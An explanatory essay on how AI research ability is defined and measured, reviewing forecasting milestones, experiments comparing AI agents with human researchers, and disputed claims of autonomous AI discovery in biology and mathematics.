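The definition measures the length of tasks by how long they would take a skilled human researcher. It mentions no other human researcher and, despite its name, doesn't compare the system with an intern. A system would satisfy it by completing a range of well-specified research tasks, including some that would take a person several days, while people choose the tasks and steer the work.

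The definition sets no success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten could arguably qualify. It also doesn't limit the cost or the number of times a person may step in. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, but the announcement gives no threshold for them. The company's published figure on human interventions covers tasks of four to eight hours, well short of a few days.

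The wording has also varied. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the target "an intern-level AI research assistant" in October 2025. In March 2026, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* described it as an "autonomous AI research intern". By September, OpenAI was describing a system that works under human direction. "Autonomous" may have been the magazine's word rather than a promise from the company, but a reader who took it literally would have expected more than OpenAI announced.

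The next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is vaguer. OpenAI says it should "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" (alignment means making AI systems act as people intend). On the weakest reading, a system would meet this goal by finding a useful improvement to a training method after a person approved the plan, which some existing systems could probably do.

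Other descriptions of the goal are much stronger. Altman spoke of "a legitimate AI researcher", which suggests parity with a professional but doesn't specify how senior. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Heaven reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI could therefore claim success in 2028 with something close to either one researcher who needs supervision or a whole laboratory, which are very different targets.

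### AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland instead define a superhuman AI researcher as one that can "do the job of the best human AI researcher" 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget.

For a company with 300 researchers, this standard requires 9,000 agents, each able to finish in a day what would take the best researcher 30 days. The speed refers to completed tasks, so a system that works 30 times as fast but needs three attempts at each task would fall short. The agents must also cover the specialities of other top researchers.

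Together, those agents would do as much work as 270,000 of the best researchers, or 900 for each person the company employs. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a system to improve algorithms only about 25 times as fast as humans alone would. Their estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on surveys of AI researchers, but it makes sense that progress would speed up by less than the increase in labor, since experiments still take time and computing power.

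The superhuman coder, an earlier milestone in the same forecast, has the same speed and numbers but covers only coding, so it doesn't have to choose experiments well. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* still expects the first such system to have at least the "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) of a median researcher at a leading company. The same system could therefore be superhuman compared with the best coder but only average at choosing experiments.

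The definition of the superhuman AI researcher specifies speed and numbers exactly but not quality, with no method for identifying the best human researcher or comparing an AI system's judgement with hers. Her results also depend on her team and computing budget, so an AI given the same problem wouldn't necessarily be working under the same conditions. If she spends two years on a project that changes the field, a fair rerun may be impossible because the AI would already have access to her answer.

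The next milestone depends even more on how much human researchers differ. A "superintelligent AI researcher" must exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median at the company. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain this in two ways. The first requires "2 doublings more" than the gap between the best and the median, and the second requires a gap twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The two agree only if the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median's, in which case the AI's labour must be worth 16 times the best researcher's. If the best is worth 16 times the median, the required multiple is 64 under the first and 256 under the second. Lotka's counts can't be used to estimate the ratio between the best and the median, because the definition concerns skill rather than total output.

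### Greenblatt's capability levels

Greenblatt mostly avoids choosing a particular researcher. His capability levels use much the same measure as Kwa's researcher speed-up. A factor of Y means that AI is as useful to an AI company "as having its employees run Y times faster", given that the company may spend as much on running AI as on salaries and has a reasonable period, such as six months, to adapt. His first two levels are "3x AIs" and "10x AIs". To meet the first, a company would have to show that its AI helps as much as tripling the speed of all its staff.

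He guesses that a 3x AI would feel about as smart as someone in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but with vast knowledge, speed and persistence. A 10x AI would feel like a median engineer at a top AI company. These guesses quantify the many-copies argument, since a system less able than the average junior hire would triple the value of everyone's labour. Overall AI progress would speed up less, by about 1.6 times at the 3x level and 3.2 times at the 10x level.

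How smart a system felt was a poor guide to these levels. One commenter on the post thought o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, plausibly felt as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. In METR's trial that same year, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The trial used other models, but its result gives little reason to think that staff at AI companies were working three times as fast.

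Another commenter pointed out that AI companies use older models to generate and grade training data for new ones, which their employees couldn't do by hand even at twice the speed. Under the original wording, those older models might already have more than doubled research labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or typically would do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. The narrower definition could also miss an AI that is mediocre at ordinary research tasks but transforms progress by mass-producing training material.

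Greenblatt's third level does specify which humans the AI must beat. "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TEDAI) must "strictly dominate top human experts" in virtually all mental work that people can do remotely. It must also be at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. An AI that beat every top machine learning researcher but lost to top experts in many other fields would not qualify. Greenblatt later wished he had added a separate level for AI that can fully automate AI R&D, which he thinks would probably come before TEDAI.

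Greenblatt's cost limit does not quite match his description of TEDAI as the point when human mental labour is "totally obsolete". If an expert charges $2,000 for a piece of work and the AI costs $10,000, a client who can wait may still hire the expert. The post originally required the AI to be twice as cheap. Greenblatt dropped this requirement because once AI could do the work, wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other. AI's success could therefore make a test based on current prices harder to pass. He suggests using the prices expected if AI had not automated the work, although somebody would have to estimate them.

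His highest level, "very generally superhuman" AI, is deliberately loose. He doesn't try to describe what it would look like.

### One system against these standards

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the standards are. A company has 300 researchers and an AI that does any well-defined research task as well as the company's median researcher in a tenth of the time. For as much as it spends on salaries, the company can run 9,000 copies of the AI. People still choose the questions and approve the plans. In a careful trial, the company finds that the copies help as much as having its staff work ten times as fast.

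| Standard | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| The company's median researcher | Yes on well-defined tasks; untested on choosing questions |
| OpenAI's research intern | Yes |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Yes if supervised progress is enough; no if it must set its own questions |
| Greenblatt's 10x AI | Yes, if the trial's human baseline used only AI from January 2023 |
| AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher | No: it matches the median rather than the best, and is too slow |
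| Greenblatt's TEDAI | No: it doesn't dominate top experts even in its own field |

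## Experiments that compare AI with researchers

The most direct evidence on whether AI matches researchers comes from experiments in which both do the same task. Most of these experiments test a single skill, because a whole project takes months and few researchers have time to serve as a control group.

### Predicting results

A researcher who can predict the results of experiments wastes less time on ones that fail. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built a test of this skill called BrainBench. They took 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". Test takers had to pick the original.

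The 171 neuroscientists who passed the screening got 63.4% right, and the language models averaged 81.4%. Guessing alone gives 50%, so if each side knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the people knew about 27% and the models about 63%. Counting only answers from the fifth of people who rated their own expertise highest on each question raised the human score to just 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers, which might have been in their training data. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items, and it still beat the human participants. The models did much worse when they saw the altered sentences without the background and methods, so they weren't simply spotting clumsy edits.

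However, the models and the people did slightly different tasks. The people read both versions and chose one, whereas the researchers calculated which version was more probable under each model and counted that as its choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require anything like a neuroscientist's reasoning. Recognising the real result out of two is also much easier than working out what an experiment will find.

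*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains harder questions about 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Some of the questions required a number or a written answer. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%, so the best models were slightly more accurate than the experts.

But the experts knew which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence. If a chemist can identify ten planned trials whose results she can predict with 80% accuracy, she can postpone those and use her reactor for the others. She can't choose which trials to skip using a model that is right 26% of the time if its stated confidence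 doesn't indicate when it is right.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict scientific advances. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026. Six models were asked whether a specific advance would happen by a deadline, and none was right more than 52.6% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. The models were much better at picking the method behind an advance from four options, and GPT-5.4 got 79% of these questions right.

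The low scores on the yes-or-no questions may partly reflect how the questions were selected. For example, GPT-5.4 rejected a true finding about opioid drugs because such a narrow result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That was reasonable, since almost any narrowly described finding is improbable in advance, but this one was in the test only because it had been published.

People did better than GPT-4o on a sample of 100 events in AI when both used the same background documents. They got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model, and 67% of the questions about methods, compared with 40%. But they took the test after many of the events had happened, and may have half-remembered some despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

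GPT-4o was also an old model by then. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 79% on the methods questions, against 53% for GPT-4o, so the human lead on those questions may already be gone. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4o on the yes-or-no questions, where the human lead looks more likely to last.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The best-known comparison of research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). More than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, wrote ideas or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

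In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They gave each of 43 researchers a random idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, again without revealing its source. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, which other experts then reviewed blind.

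| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead and finished behind the human ideas on every measure. There is strong statistical evidence that their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, but not for the final human lead. That lead is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but four or five reviewers scored each paper, so their scores aren't independent. Counting each idea once leaves 43 data points, too few to rule out chance.

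The experiment therefore shows that experts overrated this system's ideas when they could judge them only from written descriptions, but it doesn't establish whose ideas were better. A newer model might do better, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, found no later results for either test.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page research plans by humans and AI for eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote one plan, and three chatbots from mid-2025 wrote one each. Four senior researchers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also reviewed the plans, and they scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. Whether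 AI matched or beat the human planners therefore depended on the judge, and nobody carried out the plans to see which judges were right.

### Choosing the next step

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well AI models make these decisions, using records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from January to March 2026. It gave various models the work up to a certain point and had them propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

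All 129 cases were moments when the researcher had taken a detour, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that this "isn't a like-for-like comparison".

A model with worse judgement than the researcher could win such a test. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right, while a model would get 800 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would be right in 80 of the 100 cases the researcher got wrong, so it would win 80% of a test that used only those cases. Over all 1,000 decisions, the model would be right and the researcher wrong 80 times, and the reverse would happen 180 times. Choosing moments at random would remove this bias.

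The judging also favoured the model. The records showed the results of the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out the model's proposal, so any difficulties it would have caused remained unknown. The judge was another Claude model and may have preferred Claude's proposals, as the AI reviewers in the physics study preferred AI plans. These problems affect all the models tested, so the test is better suited to comparing models with one another than with researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% probably reflects real improvement, although each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

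### Problems with an automatic score

AI most clearly outperforms researchers on problems where a program can score every attempt. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The model is far better at this task than a researcher with one working day, but the comparison doesn't measure what a researcher could achieve in a month.

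The researchers and the AI also spent unequal time in an Anthropic project that tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97%, but they worked for a combined 800 hours, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

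*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind. The task was to find training methods that reduce a model's bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or giving in to their mistaken beliefs. For each of ten such behaviours, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

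The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, as the agents could between attempts. This was a serious handicap because each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no improvement on just one of them scored zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

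The AI score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the best would still score about five points above the average. The AI's lead over the researchers is therefore probably exaggerated. The improvement over the untrained model was real, because the leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

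The comparison looks fairer when measured in money. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude the GPU time for training runs, which was about 75 hours for the agents' methods on each failure and an hour and a half for each human idea. Someone who only wanted a working method might still choose the agents.

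Chen and colleagues also ran a more even test of who should set the direction. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, with everything else the same. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests the agents didn't need a human starting point on these problems, although the agents given a researcher's idea could abandon it after a fair try.

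### Whole projects

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed badly in another experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for GPUs and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

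Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early approaches, but they then tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours and wrote up negative results.

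Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the poor results. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no novel contribution.

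These results are evidence that Opus 4.8 couldn't match people who write papers for top conferences. They are weaker evidence about how it compares with the median researcher, who may never have had a paper accepted at one. Nobody gave a human team the same six days and $3,000, and the original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Most human submissions to such conferences are also rejected, though a score of 1 or 2 is low even for a rejected paper.

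The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. They published the expert reviews so that others can judge, but held back one of the two agent-written papers and its detailed logs because the original paper wasn't yet public. Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, so the reviews are more informative than the count. Newer models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them on more papers.

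### Why human baselines mislead

For human baselines, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. A comparison could follow all this advice and still be unfair, though the unfairness would be easier to recognise.

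Even when both sides get equal time, the winner can depend on the time limit, as it did on *PaperBench*. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes the same pattern on other AI research tasks, so plotting both sides' scores over time is better than reporting them at a single limit. Both sides also need feedback from their experiments, which the researchers in the alignment study lacked.

Choosing questions because they are easy to score can bias the result even more. Suppose 30% of the projects in a field can be scored automatically, and AI beats researchers on 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. AI would win 90% of the time in a test limited to scoreable projects, but 41% of the time in a random sample of all projects. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some research tasks are so hard to check that people and AI can both miss systematic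 errors. AI's record on scoreable problems is a poor guide to how well it does on such tasks.

A question is useless if the answer is in the AI's training data. Test designers usually avoid this by using papers published after training ended, but newer models may have been trained on those papers. BrainBench has been public since 2024, so a new model could score well on it because its training data included the answers. Agents with web access can also look up published results, which is why Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers. Human participants may also have read the answers.

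Removing the names from a paper doesn't reliably hide whether a person or an AI wrote it. The human reviewers in the physics study correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, even though all the plans had the same format and a chatbot had corrected the grammar in the human ones. They noticed signs such as round-number timelines and a lack of citations. A reviewer biased for or against AI could therefore act on that bias even in a nominally blind study.

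A large dataset can also contain few comparisons between people and AI. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 AI methods but compared people and AI on only seven problems. Running the agents another thousand times on those problems would make each AI score more precise, but it would not show how well AI would do on other problems.

### A test that would support parity

Suppose a company claims that its AI matches the average NLP researcher on projects that take about 100 hours. A convincing test could use unpublished questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did, along with the random assignment and blind review that Si and colleagues used.

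The organisers would first define who counts as a researcher, for example anyone who has published at least two NLP papers in the past three years. They would invite a random sample of these researchers to take part, paid at professional rates, and report how many declined, because the busiest and most successful people may be the least likely to accept. They would also have to say whether "average" means the mean or the median, though the two should be much closer for quality ratings than for numbers of papers.

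The questions would come from a random sample of projects that other researchers were about to start, including projects whose results a program could not score. Each question would go to one researcher and one AI system, with the same instructions, deadline and total budget for labour and computing. *TasteVal* sets a similar limit of 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours. Both sides could run experiments and change direction. The researchers could use whatever AI tools they normally use, and a second group would work without AI to show how much those tools helped.

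Each side would submit one paper per question. The AI could make 50 attempts, but would have to pay for them out of its budget and choose the best one without human help. Crashes and missed deadlines would receive the lowest score, so that the company couldn't leave them out of the results. An editor would put all the papers into a common style, and someone independent would rerun the main experiments. Several specialists would then grade each paper and guess whether the AI or the researchers wrote it. If they guessed much better than chance, the organisers couldn't describe the grading as blind.

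The organisers would also have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as parity. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small study would rarely find one. In the physics study, the average scores for human and AI plans differed by only 0.01, but with eight human plans the true difference could easily be nearly half a point in either direction.

Suppose the company has to show that its AI is no more than half a point worse than the researchers on a ten-point scale. The results of Si and colleagues imply that scores vary between projects with a standard deviation of roughly one point. With that much variation, the company would need about 63 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of passing the test if its AI were as good as the researchers. At $150 an hour, the researchers' time would cost about $945,000, which is a lot for a university group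 but not for a leading AI company.

The researchers would need to do their part only once if the organisers kept the questions and papers secret. Each new model could then attempt the same questions until the people who proposed them published their own answers.

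## Human-directed and autonomous discovery

People set the task in all of these experiments. Autonomous discovery includes choosing the question, so even a clear win for AI wouldn't have qualified. Most real projects fall between full human direction and full autonomy. Human direction consists of several separate inputs, and people can supply some and leave the rest to AI.

### What people contribute

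The table lists seven inputs, using the chemist whose catalyst fails after a week as an example. The last column suggests how to test whether an input made a difference, because a record of who did what doesn't show which contributions mattered.

| Human input | Example: the failing catalyst | How to test what it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | She asks why the catalyst fails | Let the system choose a question, and have experts rate both |
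| Supplying unpublished data | She uploads her notes on failed trials | Run the system again without the notes |
| Building the tools | A colleague writes the software that controls the reactor | Make the system write its own |
| Steering | Halfway through, she tells the system to stop blaming heat | Run it again with no messages after the first |
| Laboratory work | She loads the reactor | Have a technician follow the system's instructions without knowing the hypothesis |
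| Selecting among outputs | She picks ten of its 100 suggestions to try | Try ten at random, or the system's own top ten |
| Checking | She repeats a surprising trial and decides the result is real | Compare her verdict with the system's |

A system can be autonomous in one of these respects and directed in another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the Virtual Lab, in which language-model agents with different roles held simulated meetings and designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Some of the designs worked in laboratory tests, but a person had set the agenda, fixed the scripts for the tools and run the tests. By contrast, a mobile robotic chemist did the laboratory work itself, running 688 experiments in eight days and improving a light-driven catalyst sixfold, but people had laid out the search. A single rating, such as an automation level, can't capture this difference.

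Choosing which suggestions to test can have a large effect. Suppose five of the system's 100 suggestions for the catalyst would work. If the chemist tries ten at random, she will find an average of 0.5 that work. If she picks the ten that look most sensible and four of them work, her judgement has made the system eight times as productive. But if three of the system's own top ten would have worked, she has added only one success to what it could have done alone.

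Picking the best of many runs has the same effect. A system with a 2% chance of producing a good paper in any one run has an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 runs. Someone who sees only the good paper can't tell this system from one that nearly always succeeds. If a person has to find the good paper, the discovery also depends on her ability to recognise it. If a program can find it, for example by checking a proof, the extra runs cost money but need no human judgement.

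### The yeast laboratory

Automated discovery is older than language models. In the 2000s Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, tested them in an automated laboratory and interpreted the results. Soldatova, Wikswo and King (2024) describe two successors: Eve, for early-stage drug design, and Genesis, which they were still developing. They want Genesis to show that robot scientists can investigate an area of science "unambiguously faster, and at lower cost" than people can. A system could meet that standard with a good deal of human direction.

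Adam's generation of robots formed hypotheses within tightly controlled limits and collected only a few kinds of data. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible system, also used to study yeast, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers, including King, first gathered about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as which mutant strains grow badly in lithium. They kept only facts about things their laboratory could test.

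A program then searched these facts for logical rules that covered many strains, and found 735. It linked the rules to an existing set of measurements of amino acids in yeast cells, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium. For each hypothesis chosen for testing, an agent based on GPT-4o wrote several experimental plans, a second agent picked the best and a third turned it into instructions for machines. Robots mixed the chemicals, grew the yeast for 20 hours and took samples, and software analysed the results.

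People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates between machines, transferred files between unconnected computers, and reviewed each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limits, though they acknowledge the workflow isn't fully automated.

People still contributed a lot by defining the scope. They chose the subject of the hypotheses (nutrients and stresses), the measurements to use and the chemicals to keep in stock. After an experiment with formic acid, the software ranked the compounds in the cells by how well they predicted growth. The next experiment used aminoadipate because it was the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock. The choice of stock therefore had some influence on the system's best-known finding, that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from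 formic acid.

It is less clear who selected the hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system took the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid, while The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the researchers selected hypotheses involving five amino acids. The first round tested seven hypotheses about those five amino acids. Taking only the top one for each would have given five, so people or the software must have made some further choice.

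The system evaluated nine hypotheses, including one against data it already had. Three of its predictions about how well yeast would withstand a stress were right, three were in the wrong direction, and three tests showed no clear effect. In one of the wrong predictions, the system expected lysine to make yeast more vulnerable to a strong sugar solution, but lysine protected it. The system therefore got the direction right in three of the six tests with clear effects, which is what random guessing would achieve on average. Six cases are too few to measure its accuracy, but they are no evidence that it predicts well.

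The poor predictions don't undermine the findings, because an interaction nobody predicted can still be a new fact about yeast. But they suggest that the system contributed more by running experiments than by predicting their results. The aminoadipate result is also one of the statistically weaker findings, and both chemicals are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which complicates the measurement. Another laboratory should replicate the result before anyone treats it as sound.

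The aminoadipate experiment was also the only one that grew out of an earlier result, so the system completed the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis just once. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes this loop as "still often anecdotal" in biomedical AI. Zitnik imagines AI continuously reviewing hypotheses as results come in while scientists choose which experiments to pursue, so even a very capable system of that kind would remain human-directed.

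The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying Euronews, quotes the Chalmers researcher Ievgeniia Tiukova as saying that the system actively generates new scientific knowledge instead of just supporting decisions. It also quotes King, another Chalmers researcher, as saying that people will remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider context and ensuring ethical conduct. These claims can both be right because the decisions King leaves to people are made outside the loop that Tiukova is describing.

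### The Erdős runs

The human contribution is easier to identify in mathematics, where a system needs no laboratory and a proof assistant can check the proofs. But companies usually announce successes without saying how often the system failed, what it cost or how much mathematicians helped. Terence Tao made these criticisms in a lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) respond to them with a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

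Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website of Erdős problems, looking for ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Volunteers and researchers had already translated 50 into the proof assistant Lean. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom checked them. People therefore chose all the problems and made sure the system would be answering the right ones.

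Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt at each of 68 problems, without human guidance or internet access. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and run for up to 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. The table shows how often it solved each one and what the successful attempts cost.

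| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from the official run, 74 and 126, every time, so those successes weren't luck. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the official rules. The rise from two solved problems to five could come from larger budgets, repeated attempts or changes to the setup, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

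Reporting only the successes would greatly understate the cost. The cheapest successful attempts at the five solved problems cost about $1,600 in total, while all the attempts cost more than $220,000. Most of the money went on attempts that failed, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. A company could truthfully announce that its AI had solved five important open problems for $1,600 in computing, and a reader might reasonably but wrongly expect the next five to cost about the same.

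Human selection played little part in finding the successful proofs, because Lean identified them automatically. People did steer the work by raising the budgets, changing the agent's setup and deciding how often to retry each problem, but this didn't require them to know anything about the solutions. The figure of two is better for comparing models, because all five models had the same limits, but the figure of five better represents what mathematics gained, because a proof found on the third attempt is still valid.

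More solutions have appeared since, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's regularly updated page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by AI or people as of 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions come from OpenAI's October release. They show that AI can solve more of the problems than Astra did in the official run, but they can't be compared with Astra's 3% because OpenAI's system didn't work under the same limits.

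Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says AI systems have already made "significant autonomous contributions" to research mathematics. "Autonomous" here means the system produced the mathematics without help. Under the stricter definition, none of these solutions is autonomous, because people posed the problems and Bloom judged which were worth solving.

Choosing the problem can be a bigger contribution than it looks. thezvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often a result was missing only because nobody had asked a model the right question. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, older models proved at least one of them in ordinary chats, and apparently could have done so earlier if someone had asked. Knowing that a solution exists also helps, because it justifies continuing after the first few attempts fail.

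### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were later narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

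The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the microbial system behind well-known gene-editing tools. Anthropic called the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and said the agents had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". People posed a broad question and did the laboratory experiments. It is harder to judge how much they steered the search, because they didn't publish their exact prompts, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Asking the agents to look for anything odd would be high-level direction, but asking them to look for repeats beside the gene would nearly give away the answer.

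The scientific claim is narrower than the comparison with CRISPR suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside the enzyme, and acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself. Nobody has yet established what ART does or shown that it can edit genes. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) cites a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding a strange gene beside a cluster of repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

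A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, also relaying the New York Times, reports him as saying that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

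Mestre's group hadn't published any of this, but it had used Claude regularly for three years, and Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these drafts, which would mean he had unknowingly given the project unpublished data. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

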